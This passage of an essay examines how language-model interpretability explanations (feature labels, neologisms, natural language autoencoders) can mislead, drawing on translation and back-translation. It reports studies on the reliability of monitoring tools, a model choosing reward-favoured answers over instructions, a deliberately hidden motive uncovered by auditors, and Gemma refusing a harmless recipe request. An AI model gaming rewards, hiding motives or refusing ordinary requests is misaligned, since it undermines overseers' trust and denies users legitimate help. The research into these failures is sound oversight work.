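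Venuti wrote about literature, and researchers who label features don't use his terms, but their labels are a clear case of domestication. The label "Texas" replaces a list of numbers with a word the reader already knows. It reads so naturally that readers easily forget that somebody chose it after looking at a few dozen passages.

### How a language model labels a feature

An SAE can have millions of features, so researchers usually have a language model label them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The researchers run the network on about 500,000 tokens of text and record how active the feature is on each token. They select up to ten passages where it is most active, and five more from each quarter of the range of non-zero activations, so that the labelling model also sees weaker cases. Each passage contains the token where the activation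 was recorded and up to 32 tokens before it. The labelling model then describes what the passages have in common.

A second model then tests the description on new text. It sees the label but not the activations, and has to predict them. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, distinguishes three versions of this test. In detection, the model judges whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens carry marks, and the model judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. In simulation, it predicts a number for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. Fuzzing uses balanced accuracy,

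$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of active passages judged correctly} + \text{share of inactive passages judged correctly}\big),$$

so a model that always answers "yes" gets 0.5.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports an average score of 0.839 on a detection test for an SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. The score hardly changed over five repetitions with different random choices, though a stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked several other measures on artificial features whose true identity was known, but could not check labels this way because artificial features have no meaning to put into words.

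Chen shows that a simple rule can score higher than this without using the label. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their labels and test results, bases its fuzzing tests on GPT-2 Small on 17-token passages cut around the feature's strongest activation. The ninth token is therefore nearly always the important one, and it is almost never marked in passages where the feature is inactive. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked scored 0.979, while the language models that read the labels scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, but a rule that only counts the marks, and so depends less on the reconstruction, scored 0.969.

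The language models don't seem to have exploited this shortcut much, although there were only 16 cases for each model in which Chen could tell. Their scores may well reflect the labels. To be sure, one needs a comparison with wrong labels, and Chen made one on ordinary text without the shortcut. Over 49 features, a commercial model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it read the right labels, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. So the labels do contain real information, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in the activations. (When Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023, they used it on single neurons. In Chen's sample of 400 of those neurons, GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.160.)

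The score also depends on which inactive passages are chosen. Suppose a feature is active only on dogs and its label is "animals". Of 50 random passages in which it is inactive, perhaps two mention an animal, so a reader who applies the label perfectly gets all the active passages and 48 of the 50 inactive ones right, for a score of 0.98. If the inactive passages are all about cats and horses, the same reader gets them all wrong and scores 0.5, which is no better than guessing. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes a harder test of this kind, using passages that activate a similar feature but not the labelled one.

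### False friends

Nida warned translators about false friends, words that look equivalent in two languages but aren't. French *demander* means "to ask", not "to demand", and Spanish *ignorar* usually means "not to know" rather than "to ignore". False friends are dangerous because translators see no reason to look them up.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found something similar in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that most activated one neuron, number 221 in the last layer, had different themes in different datasets. Among questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel", which would suggest the label "song titles". Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described events, and in a collection of novels, they described people taking out a document,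 a business card or a walkie-talkie.

Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set was chosen. Both people found a pattern in the ten sentences that activated a neuron most for 20 of 25 neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

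Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences that lie furthest in any direction are likely to be neighbours, and neighbours usually have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of activation space, so the neighbours change with the collection. Patterns would appear even if the direction meant nothing, and both annotators found them for 27 of 33 directions picked at random. Being able to label a direction easily is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it to represent anything.

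A linguist who learned French only from court records would translate *avocat* as "lawyer", and one who learned it only from recipes would translate it as "avocado". Each translation would fit every sentence that linguist had seen. A label based on one collection of text can be incomplete in the same way, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing labels on several collections. Showing labellers weakly activating passages as well as the strongest ones gives some protection against this error, but not if all the passages come from the same kind of text.

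### Features with holes in them

SAE features are usually more specific than neurons, but their labels can fail in another way. When researchers give an SAE a larger dictionary, a general feature often splits into narrower ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving no feature for punctuation in general. Splitting need not be a problem, since each narrower feature can have an accurate label.

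Absorption is worse, because the general feature survives with exceptions that nobody would guess. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied a feature in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with that letter, but not on "short". Another feature, active on forms of "short", carried the first-letter information instead. Ablating this second feature reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other feature did. The ablation had little effect once the part of the feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction was removed.

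The cause is that SAE training penalises feature activity. Let $d_S$ be the vector for starting with S and $d_{\text{short}}$ the vector for the word itself, so that the activation on "short" contains $d_S + d_{\text{short}}$. If each vector has its own dictionary entry, the SAE needs two active features to reconstruct this sum. But every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so the SAE can store the sum as one entry and leave the "starts with S" feature off. The reconstruction is just as good with one active feature instead of two, so training favours the single entry.

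Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data in which one feature was present 25 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent. When the two were independent, the SAE recovered both perfectly. When the rare feature occurred only with the common one, the SAE's version of the common feature switched off whenever the rare one was present, so it missed a fifth of the common feature's occurrences. They also found absorption in every SAE they tested on a real language model, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs.

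Newer designs help with splitting and absorption. A Matryoshka SAE nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, and the small ones must reconstruct the activation on their own, which helps keep general features general. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports that Matryoshka SAEs and its own design, which arranges features in a hierarchy, both do better on these problems than a common older type.

The usual scores are unlikely to reveal that a feature misses some of the cases its label covers. Random passages in which the feature is inactive will seldom contain "short", so the label "starts with S" will score well. A better test starts from the label. The researcher lists words that begin with S and checks whether the feature is active on each, which is roughly how Chanin and colleagues found the problem. An overseer who uses a "deception" feature as an alarm needs this kind of test most, since the feature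 may not activate on a kind of deception that has its own feature.

In this case the network has the reader's concept, "starts with S", and the SAE's feature leaves out the word "short". The model can spell "short", and a simple classifier trained on the same activations recognises its first letter. A new word for the SAE's version, "starts with S unless the word is 'short'", would describe the SAE rather than the network and, like Burton's English, would make the source look stranger than it is.

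### New words for machine concepts

Sometimes, though, the network's concept may differ from ours. In the paper that compared interpretability to translating *gezelligheid*, Hewitt and colleagues argue for inventing new words. They discuss a single neuron, found in 2017 and named the "sentiment neuron" by its discoverers, whose activation followed the sentiment of a text fairly well. Hewitt and colleagues would rather call its concept $\text{sentiment}_M$, with an M for machine, to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet. As in Venuti's argument, the odd-looking word stops the reader from assuming that everything is familiar.

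They also propose a way to teach such words to a model. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The researchers add a new token $w$ with an embedding $E_w$ of its own. They put the token into ordinary requests, such as "Give me a $w$ answer", and pair each request with a response $y_c$ that shows the intended concept and a response $y_r$ that doesn't. Training then solves

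$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big],$$

where $x$ is the request and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is lower when the model favours $y_c$ over $y_r$. Nothing but $E_w$ changes, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

Two of their new words express human concepts to the model. One made Google's Gemma much better at writing answers of a requested length. The other is a request for varied answers. When they repeatedly asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including the right number. Adding the new word to the request made its guesses vary much more.

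A third word conveys a concept from the model to people, which is the direction that matters for explanation. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers out of 5, and trained a word, $\text{good}_M$, on its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely $\text{good}_M$, Gemma gave an effusive one. Asked for one that was extremely not $\text{good}_M$, it refused, saying that unsafe cooking was not recommended. Refusals were often the answers it scored lowest, though the average difference was small (3.8 against 3.2).

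A new word can steer a model's answers without a person being able to understand it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, and prompted Gemma to describe each one in English. They tested each description by substituting it for the word in the request and measuring how far it moved the model's answers from their usual character towards the training examples. On average, the new words moved the answers 92 per cent of the way, and the descriptions, which another model had compiled from Gemma's answers, moved them 83 per cent. Gemma's first single-word synonym moved them 25 per cent.

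Some of the synonyms were very strange. For a word that meant "in a single sentence", Gemma suggested "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model, fell from 37 to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym. Like *demander*, it is a false friend, because an English reader who found it in an explanation would recognise the word but misunderstand it.

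These results partly support the objection that existing words are enough if we use plenty of them. Hewitt and colleagues had replied in the earlier paper that long descriptions are clumsy, and that we would struggle without a short word like "house". That is a good reason to have new words, but it concerns convenience more than accuracy. However, a description can have the right effect without having the right meaning. The description of the wrong-answer word was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters. It scored 127 per cent, meaning it produced worse answers than the examples it was supposed to describe.

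Hewitt and colleagues expect machines that surpass us to diverge from our concepts. Another objection is that better models will come to share them, which would remove the problem. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence of divergence in a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy falls to between 50 and 65 per cent in its deeper layers.

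The new words are also limited as explanations because researchers train them on examples of behaviour, not on a particular activation or circuit. $\text{good}_M$ therefore names something the model does without specifying how. Hewitt and colleagues accept that new words don't settle whether an explanation is faithful, and they count a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful.

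### Teaching grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract concepts from it that human players lacked.

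They began with positions where AlphaZero had considered several lines of play and preferred one. For each position they looked for a vector $v$, with most of its entries zero, such that

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ is the activation along the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ the activation along a worse one. Such a vector is a candidate for the idea behind the plan. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.) They then tried to teach each candidate to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on positions that exemplified the concept. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They dropped a further 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own.

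Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They solved puzzles based on the concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or a description for any of the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
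| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated to the same square. The reason for the detour becomes clear four moves later, when AlphaZero gives up its queen, which works only because that pawn has moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept beforehand and two of the four afterwards.

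The evidence is only suggestive. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that spread of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3. When they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, it learned more from the concept's positions than from random positions from AlphaZero's games. The grandmaster study had no such control group, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for odd moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and describe the study as a proof of concept.

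Their method brings the reader about as close to the network's own concepts as anyone can. They say these concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying, and their attempts produce labels like "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would not help anyone find the bishop move. Examples conveyed more than the label could. But the students were four of the best players in the world, they spent a long time on each puzzle, and they still missed about half afterwards.

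### Who has to learn the word?

A program that monitors a network can track a feature by its number, so it needs no descriptive label and a wrong one won't affect it. For example, the "starts with S" feature is number 6510 in its SAE. The number uses none of the reader's concepts, so it carries no false associations, but a reader can't tell from it what the feature represents.

Researchers who study the same network every day can learn some new vocabulary, just as chess players learn what a fork and a pin are. They also gain the most from it, because they are the most likely to build further work on a label that is wrong in borderline cases. But they can do this only for a few important concepts, since nobody could learn 16 million new words, one for every feature in the SAE that OpenAI trained on GPT-4. New words can also cause problems for language models. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient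 Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a finding that replacing one word in a sentence with a recently coined near-synonym almost halved the quality of machine translation on average.

A regulator or an outside auditor may have only a few days to read an explanation and no reason to learn a vocabulary that applies to one model. A familiar label is usually their only practical choice, but they risk trusting it in the cases where it fails. Schleiermacher's warning against mixing methods matters less here than in translating a novel, because adding a note to a label doesn't spoil the reading. "Starts with S (not active on 'short')" takes slightly longer to read than "starts with S", but an auditor who sees it knows to ask which other words are missing.

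## Can an explanation be checked by translating it back?

An overseer who can't read activations is much like a researcher who has a questionnaire translated into a language she doesn't know. Survey researchers often check such a translation by having someone translate it back into the original language. Anthropic has built a tool that does something very similar with activations. Its developers don't draw the comparison, but the tool shares some weaknesses that survey researchers had already found in back-translation.

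### Back-translation in surveys

The European Quality of Life Survey asks people in many countries the same questions. If people in one country report more depression than people in another, the researchers need to be sure that the wording didn't cause the difference. Few of them can read every version, so they use back-translation. One translator translates the English questions into German, for example, and another, who hasn't seen the English, translates them back. The researchers then compare the two English versions and, where these differ, correct the German.

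The psychologist Richard Brislin popularised back-translation in 1970, though others had used it before him. He cited an earlier survey in Laos whose organiser could find nobody to translate from English into Lao. The questions went from English to Thai to Lao and back by the same route, and some changed considerably. For his own experiments, Brislin had 94 bilingual people from the University of Guam, representing ten languages, translate or back-translate six essays. Bundgaard and Nisbeth Brøgger (2018) observe in *«Don’t fix bad translations»* that back-translation has since become standard in the health sciences.

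Brislin knew that a close match could be misleading, but as Dept (2020) points out in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in a translated test*, people often forget that he described the method's shortcomings. Both translators may follow a convention of always exchanging the same two words, such as *amigo* and "friend", even if the words aren't equivalent. A skilful back-translator may also work out the meaning behind a poor translation and repair it, which is why researchers tell back-translators to leave mistakes alone. Or the first translator may have kept the English grammar, which makes the text easy to translate back but useless for people who speak only the other language.

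Behr, in *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017), examined the records of the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. She had other people repeat the official comparison between the original questions and the back-translations, and they did not consistently find the same faults. She also had native speakers check the translations themselves, which showed that back-translation had uncovered some real problems but had also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many others.

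Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give examples from her study. Translating back exposed an error in a question about charities, where "campaigning" came back as "election campaigning" because the German translator had written *Wahlkampf*. It missed an error in the translation of "I have felt downhearted and depressed", which came back as "I've felt low and depressed". The German version used *depressiv*, which is closer to a diagnosis than to a bad mood, but the English word "depressed" covers both. Translating back also made a sound translation look wrong when "a club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation".

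So a back translation can match the original even when the translation is bad, or differ from it when the translation is good. The underlying problem is that the researchers never examine the translation itself. A French questionnaire that addresses elderly patients with the familiar *tu* comes back into English with the same "you" as one that uses the polite *vous*. The Cross-cultural Survey Guidelines, quoted in cApStAn's *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*, warn that comparing the original with the back translation gives "only limited and potentially misleading insight" into the translation's quality. Behr and Hanke prefer to have a team of translators review the translated text in its own language.

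### From activation to text and back

Nobody can review an explanation of an activation that way, because nobody is fluent in activations. This makes translating the explanation back more attractive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into English, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the English alone.

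The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the network under study. An activation contains as many numbers as a token's input embedding, so the researchers can insert it in a token's place. They prompt the verbalizer to describe a vector, with the activation at one position in the prompt, and it writes four or five short pieces of text. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes the description as input, and a learned adjustment turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

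Without further training, a verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore started with a round of training for both models. They cut texts off at random points and recorded the network's activation at the last token. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read each text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. For a text about Korean history that stopped at "Annals of the Jos", Claude's summary included that the name of the Joseon dynasty needed completing and that the text was in the style of a formal chronicle. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.

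Claude had no access to the activations, so its summaries were guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

After the warm start, the two models train together without any more summaries. The verbalizer describes an activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that description, and the verbalizer receives a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The reconstructor is trained directly to reduce its error. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style of the warm start.

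The score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives a mean squared error of 0.40 and the reconstructions give 0.12, the FVE is $1 - 0.12/0.40 = 0.70$. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Unlike loss recovered, FVE measures only how close the numbers are, not the effect on the network's predictions.

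The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8. According to Anthropic, the explanations became more informative as the reconstructions improved.

The score does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text while their FVE kept rising.

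### A private code?

Back-translators are supposed to work independently of the first translator, but a verbalizer and a reconstructor are trained together, so Brislin's worry about shared conventions applies more strongly to them. Training could in principle produce a private code in which, for example, a semicolon in the second line stands for anything related to Korea.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by rewriting the explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow with training. Making the explanations coherent, or shortening them to two or three sentences, lowered the FVE substantially. But those changes also remove information, since making a text coherent means deleting claims that contradict each other.

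This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but it doesn't exclude one that depends on content. If the verbalizer regularly gave the wrong name for a certain kind of person, the reconstructor could learn what that name indicated, and the name would survive paraphrase and translation into French. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the reconstructor that trained with the verbalizer against an independent one, which is closer to what survey researchers do. It also judges each claim in an explanation separately, because an explanation can score well as a whole while some of its claims are false.

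### Editing the explanation

With an NLA, researchers can also change the explanation, turn the new version into an activation and see whether the network behaves accordingly, a test that has no equivalent in surveys.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ends the next line with "rabbit". At the line break, before it had written any of that line, the NLA's explanation already mentioned rabbits several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor produced one activation from the original explanation and one from the edited explanation. The researchers took the difference between them, $\Delta$, and added it to the network's real activation:

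$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When $\alpha$ was 0.5 or more, so that the added vector was at least half as long as the activation, the model stopped writing "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the change worked cleanly only about half the time. One line ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

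The experiment is evidence that the model was planning its rhyme and that the explanation captured this. But the experiment used a strong intervention, and a gentler, more direct test failed. When the researchers only replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement did change the rhyme in Haiku 3.5 when applied at the layer where earlier research had located the plan.

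The test also covers only the words the researchers edited. The same explanation contained the sentence "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was nowhere in the prompt, and the mouse experiment provides no evidence for it.

Adding a vector built from a text about mice might also make a model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had a plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried a case in which the edit did not mention the answer. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. They changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. (The behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce the setup reliably through Anthropic's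 public service.)

They conclude that the explanation captured what the model believed about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker reading. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers lose points. In that case the activation affects the choice, but we don't know whether it represents a belief, a copy of the instructions or a leaning towards some answers.

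### How many of the claims are true?

Many claims in an NLA's explanations are about the text the network was reading, so researchers can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the explanations into claims and compare each with the text. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64 per cent of claims about the theme (such as that a passage concerned Korean history) were true, compared with 28 per cent of claims about particular people or things and 24 per cent of claims about finer details such as quotations. The false claims were usually on the right subject. For example, if a text is about a dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king of that dynasty whom the text never mentions.

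A confabulation is a claim that nothing in the network or its input supports. In principle, the reconstructor should discourage confabulations, since a false claim shouldn't help it find the right activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But the pattern was too noisy to identify individual false claims, and the rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat during training.

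Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs on three open models with Anthropic's method and found that unsupported claims and bad writing increased as the reconstructions improved. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. In all four, the text failed to support more than 75 per cent of the claims. The explanations were still informative. A language model that read only an explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

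One of their examples suggests how both can be true. In the text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of a man whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but they show that the passage is about somebody's real name, and two of the surnames sound a little like Grizzell.

### An autoencoder that started from falsehoods

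Lek and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and Turner that tests the link between reconstruction and truth more directly. Zhang and Turner used Anthropic's code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and varied only the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start. With ordinary summaries, their NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with the 0.75 that Anthropic had reached on the same model with five times as many documents.

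They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of every summary. After the warm start, the verbalizer ended every explanation with it. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, about an eighth of the training. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is always the same doesn't help the reconstructor distinguish one activation from another, so the verbalizer did better by using those tokens for something else.

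Next they asked Claude to weave a love of Carthage into the summaries so that it would be hard to separate from the rest. For instance, Claude compared a list of shops to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9 per cent of explanations mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6 per cent did. At the end, two explanations in 1,000 still mentioned Carthage, but neither expressed affection for it.

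These results are reassuring because they show that training can remove an opinion unrelated to the activation. The last experiment is more troubling. Zhang and Turner asked Claude for summaries that were related to the text but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop in Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The summaries weren't completely false, because Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly.

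They then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims that the finished verbalizers made about 1,000 new texts. They called a claim plausible if it was true of the text, since nobody could check whether it was true of the computation.

| Warm start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
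| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the normal one, even though more than 99 per cent of its claims were still implausible. Training made it slightly more truthful but made the normal NLA less truthful, even as the normal NLA's reconstruction score rose.

Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations, which may both be right. The reconstructor may get most of its information from the few true words. They trained another NLA on summaries cut down to the final paragraph, which describes the end of the text, and it reached 0.67. The false claims may also follow a pattern. If Claude invents one sort of nonsense for adverts and another for recipes, the reconstructor can learn to tell adverts from recipes. Survey researchers would recognise this problem, because a bad translation can still translate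 back into something close to the original.

The experiment is limited because it used a small, rather old model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a small training set. The normal NLA was also much less truthful than the one Anthropic made for Opus 4.6, so its 7.6 per cent is a poor guide to how often a better NLA is right. But the Opus NLA had a lower FVE, of 0.61. Although scores for different networks aren't strictly comparable, this gives little reason to think that an NLA with a high FVE will be truthful.

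### Identifying an activation without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the general point that the reconstructor needs enough information to tell one activation from another, and that a text can provide this without describing the activation correctly. Suppose a man at a party asks which guest is the surgeon, and his friend says, "the tall man drinking champagne". If the glass contains sparkling water, the description is false, but he will still find the surgeon. Similarly, a round trip rewards a text for identifying the activation, even if the description is false.

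*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a false claim in an explanation barely affected whether the explanation could be matched with its activation. A substitute reconstructor matched 40 explanations with their activations and was right 95.0 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. When each explanation contained one deliberately false claim, the reconstructor was still right 94.9 per cent of the time.

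The reason is partly geometric. A reconstruction is never exact, so it already lies some angle $e$ from the true activation. Changing a claim moves the reconstruction by a further angle $d$. In the experiment, this movement was almost at right angles to the existing error. For small angles, Pythagoras's theorem then gives a new error of roughly

$$\sqrt{e^2 + d^2} \approx e + \frac{d^2}{2e}.$$

If the reconstruction was already 30 degrees off and the false claim moves it by 2 degrees, the error grows by only about 0.07 degrees. In the experiment, a false claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees on average, while substituting the explanation of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. A reward based on this error will therefore penalize a verbalizer heavily for describing the wrong activation, but only slightly for adding a false detail to a description of the right one.

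False details can even help the reconstructor when there are many of them. In an informal experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, a researcher found that the text did not support about 90 per cent of the specific names, numbers and quotations in the explanations. Yet replacing all of these with others of the same kind, such as Bing Maps with Stripe Payment, lowered the FVE by 0.22 on average, while rewriting the general themes and keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.07. Anthropic's advice to trust the themes and doubt the details is sensible for human readers, but the reconstructor's score seems to depend heavily on the details.

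### Whose knowledge is it?

Even a true claim may not come from the activation. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it may have learned the fact in training. Similarly, a translator of *Les Misérables* who knows a lot about Waterloo might fill a gap in Hugo's account without noticing.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using two older methods for turning activations into text. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without any special training, while LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations. The "privileged information" in the title is information that can be obtained only by looking inside the network, not by reading its input.

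Li and colleagues began with questions that earlier researchers had used to test such methods, such as which currency a country uses. LIT answered 64 per cent correctly from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and Patchscopes answered 38 per cent correctly. An ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text also answered 64 per cent correctly. With another model, using the text alone gave better results than either method. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the original text from the activations, and answers based on the recovered text were about as good as LIT's on most of the questions. Success on these tests therefore doesn't show that a method has revealed anything beyond the input.

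To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues trained a network on biographies of people they had invented. A describing model that had never read the biographies could learn about these people only from the network's activations. LIT named the right country 72 per cent of the time when the invented facts matched what a person's name suggested, but only 3 per cent of the time when the facts were shuffled among the people. When the facts were entirely made up, including the names of foods and countries, both methods scored zero on every question.

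They also tried the reverse, teaching the made-up facts to the describing model and taking activations from a network that had never seen them. A faithful description would have contained none of these facts, but LIT gave the "correct" answer 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Lucky guesses may account for some of this, since each question had few possible answers. But the describing model can't have got words such as the names of invented foods from the activations of a network that didn't know them.

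Li and colleagues used models of about 8 billion weights and mostly simple questions, and they did not test NLAs. An NLA has at least one advantage, since its reward depends on the activation. But its verbalizer starts as a copy of the network it describes, so the two usually contain the same knowledge, which makes it harder to tell which one an explanation draws on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a verbalizer could make inferences that the activation doesn't encode. The round trip wouldn't necessarily reveal this. In one informal test, a language model wrote descriptions using the text but not the activation, and a reconstructor did about as well with them as with the verbalizer's.

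### Can training reward the truth?

Anthropic's researchers reply that they don't rely on single claims. They read explanations for themes that recur over several tokens, which are more likely to be true, and then check the idea in some other way. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA's explanations had been mentioning Russian since long before the reply. This led the researchers to suspect a particular fault in the training data, and they found it: someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original languages. The explanations were useful here even if many of their details were false. (NLAs have also helped automated auditors find a motive that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.)

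This is a good defence of NLAs as a source of ideas. But the explanation alone gave grounds only for suspecting the fault, and the evidence for it came from the training data.

Lek and colleagues tried to improve the reward, because scoring a single reconstruction can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but the average of left and right is zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is the same as it would be without the explanation. Their version, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation as well as the text. If the blurred copy could be either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" identifies it as "right" and earns a reward.

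On three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the increase in confabulation. But it does not reward truth itself, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported wording.

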